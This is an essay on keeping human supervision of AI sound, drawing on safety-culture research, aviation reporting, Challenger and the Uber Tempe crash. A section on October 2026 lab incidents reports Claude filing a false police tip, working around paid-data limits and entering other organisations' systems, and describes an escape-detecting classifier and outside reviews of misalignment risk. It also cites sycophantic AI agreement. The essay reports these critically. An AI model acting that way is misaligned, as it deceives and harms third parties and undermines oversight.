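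Beane describes research by Callen Anthony at an investment bank, where junior analysts increasingly pulled reports from software and passed them to senior partners, who valued the companies. One group instead had the juniors work through the valuations alongside the partners. This was slower and introduced mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned the whole process. The group also discovered that software packages everyone had treated as interchangeable sometimes produced valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

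### Getting experts to explain their reasoning

Experienced people who can't describe their skill in general can often say a great deal about one case. The critical decision method, which Klein and colleagues developed through interviews like those with the fire commanders, uses this. The interviewer asks the expert to describe a difficult incident, builds a timeline, then returns to each turning point to ask what the expert noticed, what else could have been going on and what a less experienced person would have done. Researchers questioned the neonatal nurses in a similar way.

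Someone who supervises AI is easier to interview than a fire commander, because the system keeps a record. A mentor who once stopped a coding agent can go through the log with the interviewer line by line and point to the entry that bothered her. Without the log, she may give a tidier account than the facts support, because she now knows how the incident ended.

Klein also developed ShadowBox, a way to use this material when the expert isn't in the room. Trainees read a scenario that pauses at several decisions. At each one they rank the options and write down their reasons, then see how a panel of experts ranked them and why. Klein and Joseph Borders reported in 2016 that military trainees with about half a day of this training matched the experts' rankings roughly a quarter better than an untrained group. Klein's company sells the method, and agreeing with experts on paper is easier than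 deciding well under pressure. Still, it is an inexpensive way for 30 newcomers to learn from five busy experts.

An office that copies this exercise needs to choose the cases carefully. A newcomer who approves all 20 proposed suspensions will agree with the panel 90% of the time if 18 are sound, but only 50% of the time if ten are. The office should also check how often each expert agrees with the rest of the panel. If the experts agree only 80% of the time, a newcomer who scores 78% has little left to learn from the exercise. The cases on which the experts disagree are probably worth discussing.

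### Bad habits that mentors pass on

A newcomer copies most of what his mentor does, and perhaps neither of them knows which parts matter. One laboratory in Collins's laser study led others to think they had to machine the electrodes very precisely, which one group found impossibly difficult. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that comparing notes could have saved about six months and £2,000, but the British universities saw each other as competitors and rarely cooperated.

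The physicists had learned to take needless care. A bad shortcut can spread in the same way and is harder to notice, because it saves time and usually does no harm. The mentor might, for example, never open the payslips when the program reports more than 95% confidence. She may have checked hundreds of such claims and found no errors, or she may have stopped checking during one busy month and never started again. The newcomer can't tell which, and learns the shortcut as the way the job is done.

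Newcomers also learn what not to mention. One Xerox technician never wrote in his manual, in case it suggested that he departed from the official procedure, and kept his tips for difficult repairs on a separate "cheat sheet". The tips may well have been good, but any trainee of his would have learned to hide things from quality inspectors, and the company couldn't correct a bad tip it never saw. Hospitals likewise didn't know how their best residents had learned, because people kept quiet about shadow learning. Neither case shows a mentor passing a bad habit to a newcomer, so it is uncertain how often this happens.

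A second mentor makes such habits easier to see. If the newcomer spends every fourth week with someone who opens all the payslips, he'll notice the difference and can ask about it. The two mentors then have to work out who is right, which neither would have done alone.

Both mentors may have learned from the same person, so the office also needs an outside reviewer, who works from the payslips without seeing what the pair decided. If the shortcut lets through a mistake in one claim out of ten, a random sample of 30 claims handled that way has a 96% chance of including at least one mistake. Asking newcomers after a month what has surprised them also helps, because they aren't yet used to the office's habits. They are more likely to answer honestly if someone other than their mentor asks.

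### When there are fewer juniors to teach

Many employers are hiring fewer of the junior staff who would have become the next mentors. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports that Anthropic is skipping entry-level hires in favour of people with long experience. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explained that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude now does much of that work.

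The trend reaches beyond AI companies. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. More experienced people in the same occupations saw no such decline. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring may explain some of this, but the age pattern is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners' work.

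Clark's reasoning makes sense for one company, as long as other companies keep training people it can hire. If all companies reason the same way, the supply of experienced people shrinks. Anthropic can outbid most employers for those who remain, but a local benefits office can't.

The shortage also arrives late. Suppose an office has 20 supervisors, two leave each year, and a replacement takes three years to train. If the office stops taking trainees for three years, those already in training fill the gaps at first, and the manager sees only the savings. Over the next three years, nobody finishes training, and the office falls to 14 supervisors. Even if the office starts recruiting again when the first gap appears, the new trainees won't be ready for another three years.

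IBM, by contrast, said in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. It also redesigned the jobs so that junior developers spend less time on routine code and more with customers. That should teach them what the software is for, but it may give them less practice at finding faults. Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman of Microsoft have proposed that senior engineers act as preceptors, as experienced nurses do for new ones, with teaching as a recognised part of their job. This addresses the problem Beane found, because senior people who are judged only on output have a strong incentive to work alone. It is too early to say whether either approach produces good supervisors.

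### Learning by directing agents

One reply is that newcomers no longer need the old junior tasks because they can learn by directing agents from their first day. A newcomer who runs three agents makes more decisions about what to build, check or reject in a month than a junior developer used to make in a year. He can also ask the agents to explain anything he doesn't understand.

This is partly right, but the developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who handed over the writing or the debugging did badly on the quiz, and a newcomer with three agents and a deadline will be tempted to hand over both. He may also get little feedback on those decisions. The residents at the second console sat through many operations too, and one senior surgeon told Beane that watching doesn't teach someone to perform.

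Software has a large advantage over surgery here. Surgical residents could learn to recover from mistakes only on patients or on a simulator in which too little went wrong. A newcomer to software can direct an agent on a copy of the trading system, let it break the order-handling code, then switch the agent off and find the fault himself. The mentor can let him struggle for an afternoon because no customer will lose an order. She should still ask him afterwards what he first thought was wrong and what changed his mind.

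## Rules and habits that support stopping and reporting

An office keeps good supervisory judgement only if its rules and habits support the people who exercise that judgement. A mentor who knows when to let a newcomer struggle will eventually retire, and the newcomer may then work for a manager who complains about every held payment. Staff must be able to stop work and admit mistakes without suffering for it, and somebody has to act on what they report.

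Safety culture is the set of shared beliefs and practices that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with other aims. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason argued that a good safety culture is above all informed, meaning that the people who run a system know how it is likely to fail. Where accidents are rare, managers get most of this knowledge from staff who report errors and near misses, and staff report these only if they expect fair treatment. The organisation must also learn from the reports and be flexible enough to let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank.

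An outsider can check what people do, but not whether they value safety. In a benefits office, Reason's five parts might become these checks.

| Part | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Informed | Ask managers and caseworkers separately how the program most often goes wrong, and compare their answers with the error log |
| Reporting | Audit a sample of cases and see how many of the errors staff had already reported |
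| Just | Read the last ten disciplinary decisions and see whether similar conduct led to similar treatment when the harm differed |
| Flexible | Find the last time a junior caseworker halted suspensions, how long it took and who could have overruled it |
| Learning | Pick ten reports from last year and see what changed, and whether the same fault came back |

These checks need interpretation. If nobody has halted suspensions for a year, the program may be very good or the staff may be afraid to halt them.

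### Error, risky habit and recklessness

People report few of their mistakes when every mistake is punished, so a "just culture" tries to limit punishment while still giving careless people a reason to change. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, set out a widely used version in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001). It sorts conduct by what the person knew and chose, regardless of the harm that resulted.

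A caseworker who clicks "approve" on the wrong line has made an error. Her manager should console her and look at the layout of the screen. A caseworker who no longer opens the payslips when the program reports more than 95% confidence has a risky habit. She either doesn't see the danger or mistakenly believes the shortcut is justified. She needs coaching, and the office needs to find out why the shortcut is attractive. A caseworker who knows that the program got a batch of claims wrong, and approves them all unread so that she can go home early, is reckless. Marx reserves punishment for people like her, who consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

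Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a caseworker opens an email in the morning warning that the new version of the program misreads four-weekly pay. At four o'clock, her manager asks her to clear the backlog by five. She approves 40 suspensions without looking at the payslips, and one of the suspensions stops a payment to a hospital cleaner, who then can't pay her rent.

Reason recommends a substitution test, which means considering whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same in that situation. If her colleagues clear backlogs in this way too, punishing her will achieve little, and the manager who set the deadline shares the responsibility. It also matters whether she connected the email with these claims. Someone who reads 60 emails a day may well forget one. If she told a colleague that some of the 40 were bound to be wrong, she knew about the risk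 and took it. Without such evidence, the office should probably coach her and stop setting such deadlines. Because of outcome bias, the manager will be tempted to count the unpaid rent against her, but she would deserve the same response if all 40 suspensions had been sound.

If everyone in an office has picked up the same dangerous habit, they will all pass the substitution test. The test helps to decide whom to blame, but it can't show that a practice is acceptable. Sidney Dekker, a former pilot who writes about accidents, also argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct doesn't exist until somebody draws it, so it matters a great deal who does. If the caseworker's manager investigates, he will be judging a decision that his own deadline helped to cause. Someone from outside the team should decide instead, and the office should publish past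 decisions without names so that staff know roughly where the line is.

### Why better hospital teams reported more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, compared eight hospital nursing units and found that those with better leadership had *more* detected medication errors. She had expected well-run teams to make fewer. Investigators looked for errors over six months, and staff answered questions about teamwork and leadership. Detected errors ranged from roughly 2 to 24 per 1,000 patient-days across the units.

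Edmondson suspected that people in the better units were more willing to talk about mistakes. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers then studied the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed errors. The ranking closely matched the rates of detected errors.

The study covered only eight units, and differences in patients or treatments could explain part of the variation. Nobody knew how many errors each unit had really made, so the study doesn't show that the better teams were safer, but it does show why a manager can't assume that a count of errors is accurate.

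Edmondson later used the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a senior colleague. *Making It Safe* (2006), Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson's study of 23 neonatal intensive care units, found that people in lower-status professions generally felt less safe speaking up than doctors did, but the difference was smaller where the doctors in charge invited and appreciated their views. Banks argues that professionals who get used to agreement from AI will tolerate less criticism from colleagues, citing a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did.

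People who feel safe don't always report problems. Anita Tucker and Edmondson observed hospital nurses for *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003) and found that the nurses mostly solved problems on the spot, for example by fetching missing supplies from elsewhere, and seldom told anyone who could remove the cause. Similarly, a developer who fixes an agent's mistake without reporting it helps the customer but not the next developer who runs into the same problem.

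The number of reported errors is the number of actual errors multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose one team of caseworkers makes 100 errors in a quarter and reports 60, while another makes 200 and reports 20. A manager who rewards low numbers of reported errors will praise the second team and teach the first to report fewer errors.

An audit can help separate how many errors a team makes from what share of them it reports. Suppose an auditor who hasn't seen the first team's reports examines a random sample of its cases and finds 20 errors, 12 of which the team had already reported. The team therefore seems to report about 60% of its errors, so its 60 reports imply a total of about 100. If the second team had reported only 2 of the 20 errors in its sample, its 20 reports would imply about 200. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. With only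 20 errors in the sample, the first team's true total could be anywhere from about 77 to 155. The estimate will be too low if some errors are so subtle that both the team and the auditor miss them.

### A reporting system that pilots use

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

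The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the next year, but pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has no power to punish pilots, so it has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with the FAA's money. NASA's analysts can phone the sender of a report for details. They then remove anything that identifies the sender, return a dated strip as proof of the report, and pass on warnings about hazards.

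The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who can prove they reported it within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years.

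Fear of suspension does little to prevent unintentional violations, so the FAA loses little by waiving the penalty for them, and it learns about hazards that would otherwise stay hidden. If the waiver also covered deliberate violations, pilots could break a rule and escape the penalty by writing to NASA afterwards. The ten-day deadline gives pilots a reason to report before they know whether anyone noticed the violation.

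Such reports are poor evidence of how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to send them and some do so mainly to protect themselves. The number of crashes the system has prevented is also hard to measure. But a single report can reveal a hazard, such as a misleading chart, whatever the pilot's motive.

An employer that supervises AI could copy most of this by having someone outside line management receive the reports and by promising, in writing, limited protection from punishment. Confidentiality is harder in a small team. If only one developer supervises the order-handling agent, removing the developer's name from a report doesn't conceal who the developer is, so the promise of protection matters more.

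### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at Berkeley began to study organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and US Navy aircraft carriers, among others.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how an aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands planes on a short, crowded deck, even though many of the sailors are young and the crew changes constantly. The ship runs by rank for much of the day, but when flying becomes intense, people defer to whoever has the relevant expertise, and even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt a landing. Several people check the same critical settings, and the crew trains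 continually.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later drew general advice from this research in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They advise organisations to treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to front-line work. They also recommend preparing to recover from surprises and letting the people with the most expertise make decisions, whatever their seniority.

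In one often repeated story, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew diverted the aircraft in the air to bases on land until they found the tool. The next day, the sailor received a formal commendation. Everyone aboard could see that he was rewarded for admitting his mistake even though it had interrupted flying, which probably did more to encourage reporting than any written policy.

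The main objection to this research is that the researchers picked organisations for their good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had bad records, so they couldn't show that these habits caused the reliability. Carriers also have large crews, public money and time to train, and they don't lose customers to competitors when they divert aircraft. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan found a series of alarming near misses in the US nuclear weapons programme, which looked highly reliable from outside. He also found evidence that secrecy and loyalty had kept the organisations involved from learning.

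The research is still useful as a description of good practice, as long as readers keep the cost in mind. Letting junior staff halt work and thanking people who admit mistakes cost almost nothing, but duplicate checks, spare staff and constant training are expensive. An office that adopts only the first two has no reason to expect a carrier's safety record.

### Paying for checks that rarely find anything

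Careful checking gets more expensive as an AI system improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research. When AI errors are rare, reviewers must put effort into checking output that is nearly always correct, and the pay needed to keep them doing it rises sharply.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a proper check takes £1 worth of a caseworker's effort and finds any error. The office can't see whether she checked, only whether a case she approved later proves wrong, and it pays her a reward for each one that doesn't. If the program gets one case in 50 wrong, checking raises her chance of the reward by two percentage points, so the reward must be at least £50 to make the effort worthwhile. If the program gets one case in 1,000 wrong, the reward must be at least £1,000, and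 the office would have to pay it for nearly every case.

No office would do that. According to the Wharton article, a rational employer may instead delay adopting the better system, choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. Many employers presumably do worse by accepting the failures while telling everyone that a person checks each case.

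The example omits conscience and pride, which also motivate real caseworkers to check. According to the Wharton article, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. The vigilance research suggests that money alone won't either, because even highly motivated people lose concentration when almost nothing happens.

The office could pay caseworkers only for the errors they catch. A £1,000 bonus paid once in 1,000 cases costs £1 a case, but it encourages people to flag anything doubtful, and somebody has to confirm that each catch is real. Alternatively, the office could plant an error in one case in 100 and also withhold the reward when a caseworker misses a planted one. She would then face about 11 errors in 1,000 cases instead of one, and the necessary reward would fall from £1,000 to about £91. That is still far too much for a single case, but the same reasoning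 applies to milder incentives such as promotion. Bastani and Cachon's work also supports using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to direct their effort.

### A false tip to the police

AI laboratories supervise their own models, and three events in October 2026 give some idea of how well their rules and habits support that work. The first concerns Anthropic, which on 18 July had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the tip form. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes part of the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area".

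The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never been forwarded to them. They said in a statement that technology companies must take all necessary steps to keep their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

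This was a near miss because a spam filter stopped the tip before it reached a detective. The 81-day delay between the tip and the notification is more serious. Anthropic needed better monitoring if it took most of that time to notice what Claude had done, or better rules on telling the people affected if it noticed early and then waited. Any organisation that supervises AI should record the time it takes to notice a problem separately from the time it then takes to notify people, because the two delays need different remedies.

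Anthropic did better at reporting the behaviour and learning from it once it knew. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it disclosed this kind of behaviour and three others, such as working around restrictions on data that required a fee or a token. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That is a real sacrifice, because the company learns less about how Claude behaves on the live web from tests that don't use it.

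An earlier search shows that a laboratory's count of incidents depends on how thoroughly it searches. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of records. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, dating from January.

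Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found the same four incidents again, with no others as severe. That is reassuring, like an audit that turns up only errors staff have already reported, but four is a small number. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four again.

A laboratory that has disclosed no incidents may not have looked for any. Cameron, in *When AI crosses the line*, notes that the Hugging Face break-in became known because the victim found it first. Anthropic has since changed its own monitoring, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier meant to detect models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

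### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

The outside evaluator was METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models. In October, it reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, the possibility that they would pursue aims nobody intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

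Independent readers of the company's internal version found examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who relied on the public version would therefore have been misinformed on a point that matters for supervision, and they learned of it only because the independent readers had seen the internal version.

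Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. The publication of an unflattering review is fairly good evidence that Anthropic didn't use its power this time, but readers would never hear of a review it blocked. The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had better terms. METR had much more access, and although Anthropic could redact non-public information, METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

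Some critics think reviews like these can't restrain a laboratory. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The last point seems strongest. NASA can't punish pilots either, but no airline can end NASA's role, and a regulator with real powers acts on what NASA learns. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a problem at an earlier stage, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify.

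METR's reviews gave the public information that was not in Anthropic's report, so they are useful for an informed culture even though METR can't order anyone to stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concludes overall that the company's safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate, which fits this mixed evidence.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

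On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

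The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement.

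Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to make a system safer. An AI company has secrets that could do harm in the wrong hands, and it must be able to dismiss people who knowingly leak them. Outsiders can't say whether the dismissals were fair, because the just-culture test depends on facts that aren't public: what the researchers shared, what the policy said about METR, and whether colleagues in the same role had done the same.

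Their effect on other staff is easier to judge. If Korbak's account is accurate, even he doesn't know exactly what he did wrong, and his former colleagues are unlikely to know what is allowed. Some will probably tell outside evaluators less than the rules permit. OpenAI could limit the damage without revealing secrets by having an independent person review the case and publishing clear guidance on what staff may tell evaluators. An assessor could then check whether staff raise as many concerns as they did before October.

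### Whether "safety culture" explains anything

Many researchers find the term "safety culture" too vague to be useful. Frank Guldenmund's review *The Nature of Safety Culture* (2000) found many competing definitions and little agreement about how culture affects safety. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always say that the culture was bad, but this explains nothing if the accident is the only evidence of a bad culture.

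The sociologist Susan Silbey makes a more serious objection in *Taming Prometheus* (2009). She argues that talk of safety culture usually treats culture as a matter of individual attitudes, which draws attention away from differences in power and shifts responsibility towards people at the bottom. The history of the term partly supports her. An international advisory group on nuclear safety introduced it in a 1986 report on Chernobyl, in which the group put most of the blame on the operators. In a revised account in 1992, the group gave far more weight to the reactor's design, which the operators could not have fixed with a better attitude. For example, the control rods could briefly increase the power when operators inserted them to shut the reactor down.

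Questionnaires about attitudes can also mislead. In *Safety Culture Assessment*, Stian Antonsen (2009) compared a staff survey on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil platform, with the findings of an investigation into a dangerous gas blowout there in 2004. The survey, done before the blowout, was favourable, but the investigators described serious failings. They may have been harsher because they knew about the blowout, but a survey that doesn't reveal such failings is still a poor safeguard.

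The best reply is to define culture by what people do, and to start with those who control money and staffing. The 1992 report on Chernobyl did some of this by keeping the term but applying it to designers and regulators as well. Some experimental evidence also supports starting with managers. For *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002), Dov Zohar gave supervisors in a maintenance centre regular feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety. Minor injuries fell in their groups but not in the comparison groups, although nobody had tried to change the workers' attitudes directly.

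This reply incorporates much of Silbey's objection, because it makes budgets and authority part of what an assessor has to examine. In the benefits office, the assessor has to find out how many minutes each caseworker has for a case, who can overrule a stop, and whose budget pays for the delay. If the office has halved the time for each case since last year, the assessor should expect worse checking even if every caseworker says that safety comes first.

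## How pressure for results weakens safe practice

An office can halve the time it spends checking each case without anyone deciding to do so. Suppose caseworkers take ten minutes to check a proposed suspension, and each month they get 3% faster because the queue is long and nothing has gone wrong. They save 18 seconds per check in the first month and less in each later month. After two years, a check takes less than five minutes. A manager who compares each month only with the one before will never see a change large enough to ask about.

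### Rasmussen's three limits

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk, explained this kind of decline with a diagram in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997).

The diagram is a triangle with a vertical side on the left and a point on the right. The upper side is the limit of cost, beyond which the organisation fails financially. The lower side is the limit of workload, beyond which people can't or won't do the job. The vertical side is the limit of safety, beyond which an accident may happen. A dot inside the triangle shows how people currently work.

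An arrow from the cost limit points down and to the left, because managers push for efficiency. Another from the workload limit points up and to the left, because people look for easier ways to do things. The upward and downward pushes partly cancel out, but both arrows push the dot left, towards the safety limit. A third arrow, pointing right, shows safety campaigns pushing back. A dashed line just to the right of the safety limit marks where people believe the limit is, and the gap between the two lines is their margin for error.

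The dot also jitters, because people work slightly differently from day to day. Rasmussen compared this to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Pressure determines which variations last. A caseworker who skips the payslips on a busy Tuesday and finishes on time has a reason to skip them again on Wednesday.

People would probably stop sooner if they could see the safety limit, but several layers of protection hide it. Suppose a company's coding agents produce 100 serious faults a year, and three independent checks each miss a tenth of the faults that reach them. On average, one fault gets through every ten years. If one check starts missing half, a fault gets through every two years, and the company still has about a 60% chance of a year with none. If a second check also starts missing half, two or three faults get through every year.

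The people responsible for one check may not know that another has deteriorated. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, killing 193 people. Different people had made decisions about the ship's stability, passenger numbers, timetable and how it docked. Each was trying to save time or money in one part of the operation, and none could easily see how the decisions combined.

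Rasmussen doubted that widening the safety margin would help for long, because people adapt to it, as drivers may with better brakes. Campaigns for a good safety culture work only while they continue. He preferred to show people where the limit is and let them practise working near it. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, he likewise argued that companies facing competition need visible indicators of where safe conditions end.

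The diagram shows which way organisations drift but not how fast, and it doesn't help anyone find the safety limit in a particular office. Rasmussen also relied heavily on investigations of disasters, which reveal little about how often organisations drift towards the limit and then stop.

### Damaged seals on the space shuttle

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied one such decline in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, with the second as a backup. The designers had expected hot gas would never touch either seal.

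The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to a 1977 test in which a joint opened under pressure instead of closing. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that year that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He repeated the warning in memos that his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979, and the commission found no reply to them. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, fitted larger O-rings but kept the basic design. The shuttle first flew in 1981.

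| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Why flights continued |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into an O-ring | The top-level review for the next flight did not hear about it |
| February 1984 | Gas had eaten 0.040 inches into an O-ring in a similar joint | The damage was no worse than before, and in tests a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed the first O-ring in two joints, after the coldest launch so far | The second O-ring had held |
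| April 1985 | The first O-ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and gas had damaged the second | Marshall imposed a formal launch restriction, then waived it for each later flight |

In December 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center formally accepted that the second O-ring might not work once the joint opened, but people still counted on it in 1985.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a safety standard because nothing bad has followed. At NASA, engineers found damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle then flew safely, and the next review started from the new standard. Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules to stay on schedule, but found that they had mostly followed NASA's procedures, which allowed waivers. The commission was harsher on the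 managers and said they had played down the problem in briefings. Vaughan and the commission agreed that NASA accepted more damage as more appeared.

The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. Company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected the calls for a delay, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall center. The Presidential Commission found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the engineers' objections. The launch pad was at 36°F that morning, according to Amy Shira Teitel's article for the History Channel.

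The engineers might have made a stronger case if that night's discussion had included the flights without O-ring damage. It compared only the flights with damage, some of which had taken place in warm weather. The commission later looked at both groups. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the seven flights with damage would include all four cold ones only about once in 300 times. A supervisor who studies only an agent's failures can miss a pattern in the same way.

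Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* recounts that the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next". NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle, but by the rule of thumb for clean samples, that record is compatible with a risk of disaster as high as one in eight per flight.

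Many surprising results are harmless, and engineers learn which ones by working with them. Accepting one is reasonable when someone can explain what caused it and what will keep it from getting worse. Thiokol's tests showed how much damage a space shuttle O-ring could survive, but not what would keep the damage on the next flight within that limit. A developer should ask what causes the failures and what will keep them from getting worse before telling colleagues to ignore a test that an agent's code fails now and then.

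### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the automated driving failed. The times below come from the reconstruction of the final seconds by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

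| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, and the software classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched between "other" and "vehicle", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | The software classed her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
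| 1.5 | The software classed her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software classed her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alarm sounded and the software started a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer, which switched off the automated driving |
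| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software changed Herzberg's classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them. Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause to prevent violent braking at false alarms. When the pause ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not if it could only make the crash less severe.

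An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times before.

Uber had weakened three other protections before that evening. The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber's automated driving system switched it off, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the speed of impact to below ten miles an hour in the other three.

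Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road while another sat in the passenger seat and recorded anything unusual. A new tablet made recording easier, so Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. That person had more to do and no longer had a colleague who might notice the danger or object to phone use.

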